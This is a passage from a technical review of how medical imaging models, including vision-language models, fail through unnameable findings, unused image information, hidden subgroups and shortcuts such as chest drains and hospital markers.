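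The other intervention trained the two models on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of images and no names. Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. Its accuracy also rose on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, from 34.2% to 99.4% on small mazes and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the largest. The model had apparently learned to compare shapes by their appearance. It could not have learned names for shapes it had never seen, and its logit-lens distances were lower than after it had learned ordinary names.

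The models can therefore solve the task by using names, and they can also learn another way, though it is less certain how far that second way extends. On photographs, training with squiggles raised Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy from 36.6% to 52.3% for named points, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% for unnamed ones. This widened the gap between named and unnamed points, which the training might have been expected to close.

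### The argument for medical systems

The argument that medical systems will have the same weakness needs four premises:

1. Medical vision-language models come from the same kind of training as the general models in the study.
2. Doctors can see some findings for which they have no agreed term.
3. The models' activations contain enough information to recognise those findings.
4. The models answer medical questions by turning the image into words.

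If all four are true, a medical model should do worse on unnameable cases than on nameable ones that are equally easy to see.

It is well established that medical models share training with general ones. Kale and Bajwa describe HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu as medical versions of the general model Qwen2.5-VL, and MedGemma derives from Gemma 3, a family that *VLMs Need Words* tested. It is also hard to dispute that some findings have no agreed term, since the radiologists in Nabulsi and colleagues' study disagreed about some abnormal films.

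The premise about activations is much less certain. A pedal takes up a fair part of a photograph, but in the dataset Kale and Bajwa used, the typical pneumothorax outline covered 0.8% of the X-ray. A model might lose such a small, faint sign before language plays any role, in which case the lack of a name would make no difference. The premise is also hard to check because most medical probes need labelled examples of the finding.

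The premise about words rests on matching points between two images, a task that doctors seldom give a model. It resembles comparing a new film with an old one. Most medical tests show a single image and ask about a disease by name, so the model only has to decide whether the name applies. Medical terms also differ from a word like "pedal", which names an object. "Consolidation" describes an appearance, and "pneumonia" is a conclusion that doctors usually draw from symptoms and blood tests as well as the film.

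None of this applies directly to a conventional classifier, which has no language pathway and whose only "names" are its labels. It could learn to detect an appearance that no one can describe, given enough labelled examples. It may still discard information that its labels do not require, as Shi and colleagues found when they compared a network's last two layers, but this happens because of the label schema, not because a word is missing.

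A direct test would compare nameable and unnameable medical cases that are similarly visible. The medical studies so far cover only named findings, so they can test parts of the argument but not its conclusion.

### A name does not guarantee detection

A familiar name did not help HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, whose fluent answers denied all 432 pneumothoraces from ChestX-ray14. Kale and Bajwa went to some trouble to rule out simple explanations. Qwen2.5-VL still found none when they used three other forms of the question or, in a sample of 100, showed the X-rays at full resolution. When they made HuatuoGPT-Vision answer in one word, it said yes to 79% of films with a nodule and 69% of those with an effusion, but only 6% of those with a pneumothorax. (Its false positives for nodules and effusions rose by about as much, so it had become readier to say yes and no better at detection.)

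They then repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists have outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again found none of 432, including the 144 largest, so faulty labels do not explain the fluent denials.

Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activations to find out whether the models had the information. They also recorded each model's answer score, which measures how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" before it produced a word.

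| Model | Sensitivity, ChestX-ray14 | AUC of answer score, ChestX-ray14 | AUC of probe, ChestX-ray14 | Sensitivity, SIIM-ACR | AUC of probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 0.671 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.861 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma | 0.377 | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.470 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0 | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally and suppress it in their answers. The SIIM-ACR results support this, because probes with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 clearly detected some signal in models that never answered yes. The ChestX-ray14 results support it less well, because the probes did no better than the models' own answer scores, and both were poor. A lower threshold would make Qwen2.5-VL sometimes answer yes, but with an AUC of 0.586 its answers would be only slightly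 better than chance.

The probe may also have used chest drains to detect pneumothorax. When it was limited to pneumothorax films without a visible drain, its AUC fell to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.41 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, no better than guessing. Only 92 films qualified, though, and a model had labelled them as drain-free. In another check, removing drain information from the activations changed the AUC by no more than 0.067. The outlines in SIIM-ACR confirm that a pneumothorax is present, but an outlined film can also show a drain, so the probe may have partly relied on drains there too.

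The size of the problem also differs between models with a common origin. Lingshu finds most of the cases that HuatuoGPT-Vision misses completely. Since they share a vocabulary, the difference must come from how their medical training connected the word to the image.

### Detecting a lesion and judging its outline

A model that reports a lesion may be unable to identify its boundaries. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,400 questions about 2,100 chest X-rays. The questions cover seven findings, including pneumonia, effusion and an enlarged heart, but leave out pneumothorax because no program could outline it reliably. Six medical experts selected the correct outlines and reviewed the questions.

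The questions follow the order in which a radiologist might work. The first is whether a named lesion is present, and the second is whether an outline drawn on the film needs major correction. If it does, the model selects the points where the outline should grow or shrink, then chooses the corrected version from four candidates. The final questions cover the lesion's location, spread, severity and which side is worse. The table shows the best result among the 14 models at each stage, with earlier mistakes corrected so that they did not carry over.

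| Stage | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lesion present? | Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% |
| Does the outline need correction? | Gemini-3.1-pro | 57.1% |
| Correct the outline (all parts right) | Gemini-3.1-pro | 10.9% |
| Describe the lesion (all parts right) | Gemini-3.1-pro | 35.3% |

Chance accuracy is 50% for judging the outline. For detection, the baseline should be 67%, because two-thirds of the films show the lesion. MedGemma1.5-4B scored 66.8% by answering yes almost every time.

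The fall from 92.2% to 57.1% may reflect more than the difference between things with a name, such as a lesion, and things without one, such as a slightly wrong bulge in its outline. The later tasks are also harder in other ways, and some require every part of an answer to be right. Models struggled with named details too. The best score for location was 64.7%, even though the models only had to choose from a list of lung regions.

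One result goes against the idea that models cannot compare what they cannot name. Choi and colleagues asked models to pick the best of four outlines that differed only in the path of a line. GPT-5.4 was right 69.9% of the time and Gemini-3.1-pro 68.4%, while guessing would give 25%. Most of the smaller and medical models did much worse, and the five medical models scored between 22% and 26%.

Medical training did not help with the other detailed tasks either. Hulu-Med-32B detected lesions about as well as the best general models, at 91.4%, but described them fully in only 4.6% of cases. Choi and colleagues suspect that medical training teaches patterns of medical text more than it improves perception. They measured only the models' answers, so their results cannot show whether the activations contained the detail that the answers left out.

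### Training on visual details

In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the same weakness by giving models simpler tasks. Models that wrote poor reports on CT scans also failed when asked whether a particular disease was present or what a lesion's size or position was. Liu and colleagues then built Perception-Bench, which has 1.13 million test items on X-rays and CT scans. Its tasks include identifying lesion attributes, locating a named structure, naming what lies in a given region, choosing diseases from a list, checking for a single disease, and writing reports.

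Existing models scored between 27 and 41 out of 100 on lesion attributes, according to an automatic judge that compared their answers with radiologists' reports. When the models drew boxes around named findings on X-rays, the best model's boxes overlapped the correct ones by only 22% on average.

Liu and colleagues trained their own model, RadSight, on such details before training it on diagnosis. The larger version scored 54 on attributes and 35% on overlap. The smaller one reached an AUC of 0.81 on checks for single diseases, compared with 0.70 for the best existing model. RadSight was trained on the same kinds of question as those in the benchmark, so a good part of its lead was to be expected. On DeepTumorVQA, whose questions were not part of its training, the smaller version scored 44.8% and the next best model 39.6%.

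An experiment with the training stages gives better evidence that perception matters. A version of the model trained only to connect images with text scored 15.9 on a measure of how accurately its CT reports list abnormalities. Adding training on visual details raised the score to 26.2. A version that included the diagnosis stage reached 32.4, so perception training is not the only thing that helps.

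This partly resembles the matching experiment, in which training on the task worked without names. But the attributes in RadSight's training are words that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and most of the regions are labeled with the name of an organ or a disease. The model learned a richer vocabulary along with better perception. Its success suggests that weak perception limits medical models, but does not show how they would handle a finding that reports do not describe.

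### Probing the answers to medical questions

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, examined more generally how much information medical models encode but don't express in their answers. They used three public sets of questions about medical images: PathVQA, on pathology, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD, on radiology. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on up to 1,000 examples to predict the right multiple-choice answer from the model's activations at the end of the question, then compared the classifier's predictions with the model's text answers.

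The classifier usually did better. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 86.2% on PathVQA, from 76.6% to 84.1% on SLAKE and from 69.6% to 75.3% on VQA-RAD. Nourbakhsh and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is getting the knowledge out of the model.

Their own controls suggest a weaker conclusion. They retrained the classifier with every image replaced by a black one, and again with every image replaced by one from another question.

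| Qwen3-VL-8B | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in words, correct image | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| Probe, correct image | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Probe, black image | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Probe, wrong image | 65.8% | 69.1% |

On VQA-RAD, the probe was right 69.1% of the time with the wrong image, and the correct image added only 6.2 points. The rest of its accuracy came from the wording of the questions and from how often each answer is right. The correct image added more on SLAKE, 18.3 points. These controls did not include PathVQA, where the probe had its largest advantage.

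That advantage may also come from training, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained two models on the labelled data, the models' answers matched the probe on PathVQA, but the probe still led by 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and by 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD. The difference in training therefore explains only part of the original gap.

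Medical training again made no consistent difference. The probe did better on the general model in six of 14 pairs, each made up of a general model and its medical version.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can also answer a question about an X-ray without using the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a conventional classifier that received only the image.

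MedGemma-27B-text, one of the two models tested without images, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, scoring higher than two of the vision-language models. It tended to answer yes, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, where answering yes every time would have scored 100%.

To find out which systems used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In some trials the new patient had the same label for the finding, and in others the opposite label. They then looked at the answers that had originally been correct and calculated

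image use = share changed by an opposite-label swap − share changed by a same-label swap.

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of these answers when the label was opposite and 25.7% when it was the same. Its score is the difference, 22.7 percentage points. A system that ignores the image scores zero. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, scored zero because it answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label was the same as when it was opposite.

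Three vision-language models did use the image, with scores between 22.7 and 30.9 points, compared with 41.8 for the conventional classifier, a simple classifier on fixed image features. But when the X-ray was replaced with one that should have reversed their correct answers, each of the three kept about half of those answers. On questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B, the best of the three, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. The conventional classifier did slightly better, with 66.0% on the questions it could answer.

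These scores show that the image affected the answer, but they don't show whether the disease itself did. The replacement X-rays were matched only on the finding in question, so an answer could change because only one of the two X-rays showed a chest drain. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers across the three models, more than blacking out an equal area elsewhere did.

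The results varied greatly between findings with equally familiar names. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that used the image changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, three of the four changed fewer than 6%. In a separate comparison of 200 cases, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the eight systems were right between 50% and 73% of the time.

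### Telling the causes apart

A wrong answer, or a right answer reached for the wrong reason, can have at least three causes. Swapping the image and probing the activations help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Answer after an opposite-label swap | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The information is not encoded | Does not follow the finding | No better than with the wrong image |
| The information is encoded but not used | Does not follow the finding | Clearly better than with the wrong image |
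| The answer comes from the text alone | Does not change | Could be good or bad |

Squiggles are the clearest example of information that a model encodes but does not use, because the probe matched them well and the effect of training on the task confirmed that the information was there. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answered yes every time, is the clearest example of a model answering from text alone. It is harder to prove that a model has failed to encode something. The low probe scores for pneumothorax films without drains suggest such a failure, but the information could be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

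The causes can also occur together. Qwen2.5-VL always answered no to the pneumothorax question, so in practice its answer depended only on the text, yet the SIIM-ACR probe detected some information about the disease in its activations. The familiar word "pneumothorax" may even contribute to this model's failure, if training made it tend to answer no to that particular question.

Answers that a model can give from the text alone distort both accuracy and probes, so it helps to check for them first. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used factual questions about photographs of celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, and removed every question that any of their four models could answer when given a blank image. They then tested whether a model recognised the subject by asking about its real name and three false ones. If the model recognised the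 subject but still answered the factual question wrongly, they repeated the question with the name included. This corrected some of the errors, which showed that the model had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture.

Each cause needs a different repair. In a small trial, Vo and colleagues predicted the type of failure from the activations and supplied a matching remedy, such as a clearer image, the subject's name or the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Supplying a name could not work in the same way for an X-ray finding that has no name. If the model encodes such a finding, the results with squiggles suggest that training it to compare images directly could help. If it does not, the developer would first have to improve the image encoder or its training data.

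## Relabelled test sets and images from other hospitals

Researchers can also change the test without changing the trained model. They can add finer labels to the test images to split a category such as pneumothorax into subgroups and score each one separately, or they can test the model on images from another hospital. Both designs use real patients and real cues, so a failure is easier to relate to clinical practice than one caused by planted squares. But researchers can't control what else differs between the groups they compare.

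### Three ways to look for hidden strata

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem of hidden strata in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their example is a "lung cancer" label, which covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. They describe three techniques for finding such subgroups, all of which need new labels only for the test set, not for the much larger training set.

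In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images by subgroup. Professional bodies could agree on the definitions, but the method misses any subgroup the expert did not think of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list obsolete.

In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, such as a feature that is more common in missed cases than in detected ones. This requires no list of subgroups, but the expert has to spot the pattern by eye, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show one.

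In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters the images by the model's internal features and compares the clusters' error rates. A person then examines the cluster with the highest error rate to work out what its images have in common. The method fails if the model's features do not separate the poorly classified subgroup from the other images.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected a model to do worse on a subgroup that was rare, inaccurately labelled, hard to see, or lacking a shortcut present in other cases. In the longer version of their paper, published in 2020, they tested the effects of rarity and inaccurate labels using CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only. Its accuracy on the worst narrow class was sometimes more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy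 on the broad class. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance between subgroups fell by an average of 66%, so chance explains only part of the variation.

Accuracy can fall much more on one class than on the broader class containing it, even without a shortcut. Removing 75% of the dolphins from the training set lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but on marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Mislabelling a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their broad class from 87% to 82%.

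### Finer labels for hips and limbs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first applied schema completion to a Royal Adelaide Hospital hip fracture detector that had an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance.

| Fractures in the test set | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
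| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, of which about seven were cervical and four were subtle (a fracture can be both). Cervical fractures made up an eighth of the cases but more than half of the misses. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC between these subgroups and the whole were not. An audit that compared only AUCs would therefore have found no significant difference, although the model missed a tenth of subtle fractures at the threshold it used.

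The other dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of arms and hands that radiologists labelled normal or abnormal during their routine work. A radiologist later re-examined images and recorded the type of abnormality. In the table, label sensitivity is the share of images with each type of abnormality that were originally labelled abnormal.

| Type of abnormality | Share of abnormal cases | Label sensitivity | Model's sensitivity at a specificity of 0.50 |
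|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model, trained only on the labels "normal" and "abnormal", had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Hardware was the rarest type of abnormality and had less accurate labels than fractures, so neither frequency nor label accuracy explains its high score. The most likely reason is that metal is the brightest thing on an X-ray.

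Degenerative disease is both subtle and badly labelled, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Missing labels could also lower the model's measured performance, because it is penalised for scoring a "normal" test image as abnormal even when the image shows unrecorded degenerative disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they doubt that the model's weakness on degenerative disease would harm patients.

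MURA also contains a possible shortcut in the markers that identify the radiographer or the side of the body. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study in which a network trained only on the markers had an AUC of 0.638. Networks trained on whole images emphasised the markers in 89% of 500 heatmaps, but covering the markers before training slightly raised the AUC, from 0.844 to 0.857, so the networks had evidently been using a cue they did not need.

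### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The pneumothorax result came from an error audit in which a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. After the test set was reviewed again to label drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the network separately on cases with and without one. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without, and 0.87 overall.

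The weaker group matters more clinically, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas patients with a drain are already being treated. The overall figure closely matched the published result for this type of network, so a developer could have presented it in good faith as evidence that the model was ready for use. However, the finding concerns only one research model. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later found, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, that a more comprehensively trained commercial system still performed well in several pneumothorax subgroups.

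The model's precision also differed, at 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, but this is weaker evidence. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces. If both precision figures include the same false positives, the larger group will have higher precision even when the model detects both equally well. A precision of 0.90 for the drained group would then go with 0.69 for the undrained one.

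Algorithmic measurement found the same division without drain labels. It clustered the pneumothorax images by their values in the network's penultimate layer and selected two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. The method failed on MURA, where images with degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, so a person comparing the clusters would have had little reason to suspect that the disease was linked to errors.

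### What an overall AUC can hide

A simple identity relates the AUCs of the subgroups to the overall AUC, provided that every subgroup is compared with the same negatives. A random positive comes from subgroup k with probability w_k, the subgroup's share of all positives, and it then scores higher than a random negative with probability AUC_k. Therefore

AUC = Σ w_k AUC_k.

If 80% of positives have a drain and a model's AUC on them is 0.94, its overall AUC would be 0.85 even if it did no better than chance on the other 20%. Subtle fractures make up 6% of positives, so a fall of 0.20 in the AUC for that subgroup lowers the overall AUC by only 0.012.

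The identity also shows that the pneumothorax results are inconsistent. With drains in 80% of the positives, the overall AUC should be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906, but the 2019 preprint gives 0.87. The 2020 paper repeats these figures without explaining the difference, which is too large for rounding. An overall AUC of 0.87 would require drains in about 59% of the positives. The 2020 paper also gives sensitivities at a specificity of 0.50 (0.94 overall, 0.99 with a drain and 0.85 without), which imply about 64%.

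Other counts for ChestX-ray14 are closer to these figures than to 80%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in its test set, or 63%. Kale and Bajwa estimated about 54%. The 80% may describe a different set of images from the one used to calculate the AUCs, or the two subgroups may have had different negatives.

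The MURA figures are inconsistent in the same way. If 43% of abnormal cases have an AUC of 0.76, the overall AUC cannot exceed 0.90, even if every other abnormal case is ranked perfectly, yet it was 0.91. The shares and the AUCs may again come from different samples. The gap between subgroups remains despite both discrepancies, but the published shares are not a reliable basis for calculating how much a weak subgroup contributed to the overall AUC.

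### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Geirhos and colleagues took their medical example, a pneumonia detector, from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech's team used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

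| Training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Models trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The most striking figure is the combined model's 0.931 on the pooled test set, which is far above its AUC at either hospital. An average cannot be higher than all its parts, so the identity above does not apply. The two hospitals have different negatives, and the pooled AUC also includes pairs in which the positive comes from one hospital and the negative from the other:

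AUC = Σ_j Σ_k w_j v_k AUC_jk,

where w_j is the share of positives from hospital j, v_k is the share of negatives from hospital k, and AUC_jk compares the two.

Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. At those rates, in about 73% of all pairs of one positive and one negative image in the pooled test set, the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative is from NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of these pairs right without using any evidence of pneumonia. It would tie on the 25% of pairs from the same hospital and get the remaining 2% wrong, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and obtained 0.861. The combined model's AUC was 0.931, so it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

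The combined model also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so training on both hospitals did not visibly reduce performance there. However, the internal test greatly overestimated how well the model would perform in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined model's AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect of prevalence by training new models on equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the rise in internal AUC than for a drop in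 Indiana.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and most small regions of an image were enough on their own. Using images from a single hospital would not solve the problem. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%).

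Part of the drop in performance between hospitals may have causes other than shortcuts. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A model trained on one definition of pneumonia will score lower when tested on another, even if it detects signs of disease in the lungs perfectly.

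### Hip fractures with matched controls

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested for shortcuts within one health system, Mount Sinai. They kept the same trained model and the same 207 test images with fractures, but changed the test images without fractures, at each step choosing ones that matched the fracture images on more variables.

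| Negatives in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables, such as scanner and priority of the order | 0.52 |

In the last test, the confidence interval for the AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Matching for age and sex, the most obvious precaution, had revealed almost nothing. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture better than the image model, with an AUC of 0.89.

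Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model detected fractures indirectly, through the circumstances in which doctors order X-rays. This is convincing for their model, but the model was weak. It was trained on only 572 fracture images. The researchers shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten numbers from the result. This processing could easily have erased a thin fracture line, leaving the model little to use except the circumstances of the X-ray.

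They repeated the matching on the Adelaide model, which used a high-resolution crop of the hip and about twice as many training images. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so an unmeasured shortcut remains possible, but the measured ones do not explain the model's overall score. The same model missed a tenth of subtle fractures, more likely because they are hard to see than because it relied on a shortcut. The hip results are therefore an example of a hidden stratum without an evident shortcut.

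### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, researchers trained many COVID-19 detectors on positive and negative images that came from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset took its 408 positive images from an online collection, much of it cropped from figures in scientific papers, and its negatives from ChestX-ray14. In the second, both positives and negatives came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different collections and periods. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

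DeGrave and colleagues show that the AUC fell from 0.995 on images from the training source to 0.70 on images from the other source. When the two sources were swapped, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Using images from a single region therefore did not prevent the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues found the same drop in performance with simpler models, so the size of the network did not explain it. The drop also persisted when they relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. This relabelling tested whether the task might have changed between datasets, since images chosen for publication tend to show clear disease, while many Spanish patients with a positive laboratory test could have had normal lungs.

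DeGrave and colleagues then obtained more direct evidence by editing individual images. Saliency maps had highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. When they replaced the marker in a negative image with the one from a positive image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to one in two. Replacing random patches of the same size had much less effect. Putting the negative image's marker in the positive image lowered the log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the marker was a powerful cue in this pair of images but not the only one.

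Even the external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate how well the models detected disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both. A shortcut that also works at the new hospital raises scores on an external test just as it does on an internal one. Chest drains are an example, because hospitals everywhere use them.

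Later work shows that the problem depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The problem also occurs outside lung imaging. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a study of seven classes of retinal image, all pictures of diabetic eye disease came from a source with wider images. A rule based only on image width separated that class from the other six with 99.98% accuracy.

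### A gap between the sexes

Several studies had found that chest X-ray models did better for one sex than the other on some diseases, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by clustering test images by the model's features. For pneumothorax, the clusters with the best and worst scores differed in how many images showed a chest drain.

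In CheXpert, men and women with a pneumothorax had drains about equally often (50.5% and 50.2%). Among patients without a pneumothorax, drains were more common in men (23.0%) than in women (14.7%). A model that treats a drain as evidence of disease will therefore raise more false alarms in men. At these rates, a classifier that used only the drain would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, even though it doesn't use the patient's sex.

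To test this explanation, Olesen and colleagues kept the trained models and chose test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes. The difference in AUC between the sexes was highly significant in the original test set (p < 0.001) but not in the balanced one (p > 0.1). This supports drains as the main cause, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality and other illnesses also varied between the clusters. It also suggests that developers should address the effect of drains, whereas a developer who saw only the gap between the sexes might just collect more images of women.

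For atelectasis, Olesen and colleagues noticed the wires of heart monitors (ECG wires) in the clustered images, a cue that nobody had suspected. They labelled 100 images from each of four clusters.

| Images | Wires visible, best-scoring cluster | Wires visible, worst-scoring cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The model did well on X-rays that showed both wires and atelectasis and badly on those with wires but no atelectasis, as expected if it used wires as a sign of the disease. The link between wires and the difference in performance between the sexes is less certain here, because Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the test with equal numbers of wires. Very sick patients are also more likely to have wires, and their X-rays may be harder to read for other reasons.

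### Drains in a vision-language model

In an August 2026 study, Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned to match chest X-rays with medical text. They cite earlier work in which six similar models did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. They left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and trained representation probes on 17 of its layers, using ChestX-ray14 images with and without pneumothorax.

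The final probe had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 is not comparable to the gap of 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, because Pedersen and colleagues divided the negatives by drain as well as the positives. Their AUC of 0.840 therefore measures how well the probe separates sick patients who have drains from other patients who have drains, and the presence of a drain cannot help to tell these groups apart. A model could rely heavily on drains and still show no gap in this test.

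Boland and colleagues had found that small planted squares made networks overconfident in the later layers, and a drain is also small and local. In MedCLIP, the probes' confidence in the different groups began to diverge at the 13th of 16 blocks. This is some indirect evidence of a drain shortcut, but real signs of a collapsed lung could also emerge at that depth.

The drain labels are another weakness, because people assigned the positive labels but a program assigned the negative ones. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none. They also tried to compare two makes of scanner in PadChest, but the pneumothorax test set had only four positive cases from one of them, too few for any conclusion. The study shows that a shortcut known since 2018 is still hard to measure in newer models, mainly because the necessary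 labels are poor.

### What else a gap can mean

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 may exaggerate the influence of drains. Radiologists often miss small, untreated pneumothoraces, so a model that ignored drains might also do worse on the undrained group. A bias in the opposite direction could partly offset this, since a working drain removes the air and leaves less of the collapse to see. Comparing pneumothoraces of the same size with and without a drain would help to settle this, but the drain labels do not record size.

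Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide a better test, because a drain should not raise their scores if difficulty is the whole explanation. Olesen and colleagues found that it did, in both sexes, and that scores were also higher for drained patients among those with a pneumothorax. Some of the patients without a pneumothorax may have had one recently, with faint traces still visible, but difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern. Like Badgeley and colleagues' matching, this method makes the suspected cue equally common in the groups being compared and then measures the performance that remains.

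Matching discards most of the negatives, which makes the estimates less precise, and the remaining negatives may be harder to classify. An older patient who has just fallen is more likely than a random patient to have worn or previously broken bones that resemble a new fracture. These harder cases could account for some of the decline from 0.78 to 0.52.

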